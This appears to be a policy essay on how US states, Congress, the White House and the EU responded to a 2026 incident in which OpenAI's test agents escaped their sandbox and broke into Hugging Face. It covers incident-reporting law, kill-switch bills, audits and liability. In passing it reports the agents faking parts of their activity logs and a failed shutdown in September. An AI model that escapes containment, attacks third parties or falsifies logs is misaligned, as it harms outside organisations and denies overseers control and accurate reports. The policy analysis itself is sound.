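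The legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so breaking into another company does not necessarily qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

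Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably happened outside such a test, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because outsiders did not know in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The increased risk of catastrophe looked hardest to establish.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is fairly good evidence of deception. Snow may still have been right, because the hack also had to meet the catastrophe test. But the state had to decide whether a report was required before it had the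 facts the report would contain.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gap. New York's law, which does not take effect until January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours, but that shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with an incident the law doesn't cover.

California does receive some information about unreleased models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes a developer's duty to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The word "any" weakens this duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous if only an assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the August hearing, said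 it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and what they are doing about them, to the European AI Office without undue delay. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). That article is about a separate OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems, for which the Commission had received no formal report.

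*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported but may not require this for future incidents. Other lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is probably that the Act mostly regulates models on the European market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says OpenAI reported the break-in anyway, though that account comes from a business that sells compliance training.

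The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

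Unlike a letter from a legislator, the European requests could lead to a fine. The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million. In California it would owe at most $1 million per violation, much less than a large developer might spend on monitoring. The European fines are possible only if the Act applies, and the requests have not settled whether it does.

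### Bills and letters in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced two bills. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

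A kill switch would have made little difference on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff chose to let the test continue. It would have been more relevant to the failed shutdown in September. The Secretary's power to give orders would fill a larger gap, but an official could use it only after hearing that something was wrong.

The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July version would have let the government suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures. The bill came from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, whose definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. That definition would have made near misses much easier to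 cover, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists it among the draft's differences from the state laws.

On 10 August House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how the companies' agents had escaped and what had changed since, and they also called for hearings. The first letter had 29 signatures and the second had 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). As the minority party, the Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own. Mission Local reports that congressional demands for OpenAI's records had little success.

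In September, Senators John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were pursuing, respectively, a kill switch bill that Kennedy planned to introduce, a ban on superintelligence, and a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, pressed their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Opponents blocked a request for Senate action that month. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

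### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House relied more on agreement. An industry accord followed on 29 September, and the Senate held a hearing the next day. Neither creates a legal duty. On the day of the accord, the president signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

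In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the deadline but describes no penalty for missing it. No new law seems to support the deadline, and the June order had disclaimed any licensing authority. OpenAI and Anthropic had already brought in outside assessors, so the deadline will be more of a test for other developers.

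Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers may not feel free to decline the "voluntary" arrangement. Such pressure can work faster than a law, but the administration can also drop it faster, just as it emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board.

| Measure | Legal force in early December | Did it require a report of the Hugging Face break-in? |
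|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary for developers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No, it was not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act | Binding, and enforceable since August | Disputed |
| Industry accord | Voluntary | It came later |
| Auditor deadline | Unclear | It came later, and concerns audits |
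| Federal bills | None until Congress passes one | – |

### Three stronger proposals

By 4 December, three more ambitious bills were under discussion. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government staff working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, including possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Both parties, in the House |
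| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |

SAFE AI would do the most to address failures like those of July, because it covers models before they are used internally as well as externally. A law that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's test. Unlike METR's staff, SAFE AI's government evaluators would not need the company's invitation.

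Hashim considers SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but worries that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, and developers would probably have replaced their models several times by then. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, and might matter more than the rest of the bill. TSA's emergency power was useful in 2021 because it already existed.

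All three are a long way from becoming law. The sponsors of SAFE AI have released only an outline, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft about two weeks later. None of the three has had a recorded floor vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already planning for the next one.

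### What moved the politicians

The break-in clearly prompted some of these responses. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited it, and the letters, the EU's requests and California's investigation are all about agents that escaped. But the FRONTIER Act had mostly been written beforehand, which fits the pattern Kingdon described. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the first draft of its parent bill and its introduction, so work on it had begun by early June.

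Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, just as the Senate became more active, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and dozens of others cited "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act. They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. More than 1,300 employees had already signed a July statement asking for ways to pace automated AI development, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill on self-improving AI as a direct response to that statement.

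The midterm elections in November may explain why the newest bills are tougher. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That figure doesn't measure how many would change their vote over the issue, but with support so high, politicians had little to lose by backing guardrails.

The proposals' treatment of state laws roughly dates the change. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July two days after OpenAI's admission, still overrode some new state rules. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state rules. The July incident alone can't easily explain this change, because the FRONTIER Act's sponsors already knew about it when they introduced the bill. More incidents, Coxon's resignation and an election followed, too close together to separate their effects.

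It seems that Mythos got the administration's attention, the break-in gave legislators a concrete example, and the election gave more of them a reason to use it. If so, the break-in helped mostly by speeding up a process that had already started.

### The case for mandatory incident reporting

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet about the July break-in, outsiders might not have known about it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raises the question of how often this had happened at companies that decided not to mention it. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed cases of their own.

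Voluntary disclosure also lets the company set the limits of the inquiry. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or how well it had handled the incident. OpenAI later published much of the missing history, but no independent investigator has publicly tested that account.

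Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much the government could learn from it about risk, even if nobody has been hurt. They would therefore have the duty cover serious security failures, unexpected behaviour and signs of dangerous new abilities, including in models that only the developer uses. The existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate and to revise the list of reportable events as they learn more.

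They also suggest ways to keep the burden low. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice and write the full report afterwards, and it could report less urgent events periodically. Agencies could protect confidential details. They also want states to pass what they learn to the federal government, which some state laws restrict.

CIRCIA's unfinished reporting rule is a discouraging precedent, but that rule might cover more than 300,000 organisations, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. Those companies would write fewer reports, and the government could read them. Arnold, in a statement published by LawAI, a legal research group, calls for the system to be in place before the next major incident. That seems achievable if Congress passes the reporting duty separately instead of waiting for agreement on licensing.

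### Liability

Reporting lets the government learn what went wrong, but it doesn't make the company pay for the damage. SAFE AI would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In October a House Democrat also proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Either proposal would help with the fourth condition, but less so if a disaster cost more than the company was worth.

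Criminal law is a poor substitute because American law on computer break-ins generally requires intent, and OpenAI intended its agents to attack a test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what the agents did, the United States would probably call it cyber-espionage.

A civil suit from LASST, a legal nonprofit, may address some of these questions before Congress does. If the suit survives the early stages, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, including some that METR agreed not to look for. But lawsuits are slow, and an advocacy group often finds it harder than a direct victim does to show that it has the right to sue.

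Liability can also discourage reporting, because a company's lawyers will not want it to describe its mistakes to an agency if the description will be used in court. A safe harbour, like the one Congress created for companies' statements about the year 2000 computer problem, could keep the incident report out of court while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. The subject was on the agenda of CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, a panel discussion that included Arnold. A much broader safe harbour that protected any company that filed its paperwork would remove most of the incentive that liability is supposed to create.

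### Premature rules, innovation and China

In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject SB 1047, a stronger predecessor of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. They objected partly because they considered the risks "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July break-in. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal.

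The objection to acting too early is reasonable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which premature action can entrench ineffective policies and delay can leave society exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. That makes the law's silence about the July break-in more awkward, since the break-in was exactly the kind of evidence it was meant to collect. But the objection is much weaker against incident reporting than against a detailed sandbox rule, which might be out of date before it took effect.

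The administration's main concern is innovation, and the June order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Requiring approval before every release could delay useful products, and it would burden small developers more than large ones. Reporting an escape is much less of a burden. Still, if companies had to report every minor fault, the serious ones would be harder to spot, and California's Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

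The companies' own proposals deserve some caution too. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is one critic's reading of a draft, but a company that asks for regulation may not be asking for strong regulation.

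American rules also don't bind Chinese developers, and anyone can download capable models made abroad. This is a serious objection to SAFE AI's possible limits on the growth of capabilities, because if only one country slowed down, its rivals could catch up. It is a weaker objection to containment, because keeping a test offline slows a developer relatively little, and the company OpenAI's agents broke into was also in the American AI industry, not a foreign competitor. A reporting law would slow development even less.

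### Europe's postponed duties

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems while the AI Office was preparing to enforce another part of the Act. An amendment in force since 27 July moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The first had been due to begin on 2 August 2026. The duties apply to uses such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, and include keeping logs, providing human oversight and protecting the system against attack.

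European lawmakers had negotiated the delay before the July break-in became public, so they weren't ignoring it. The postponement also didn't change the duties of large model developers. But several of the high-risk duties it delayed resemble layers of containment, and they would have applied to organisations that use AI, where containment is weakest. Most of the American proposals concern developers instead. The delay also shows a weakness in using a legal deadline to bring about early reform. Unlike the year 2000, a legal deadline can be postponed by the legislature that set it whenever enough companies say they aren't ready.
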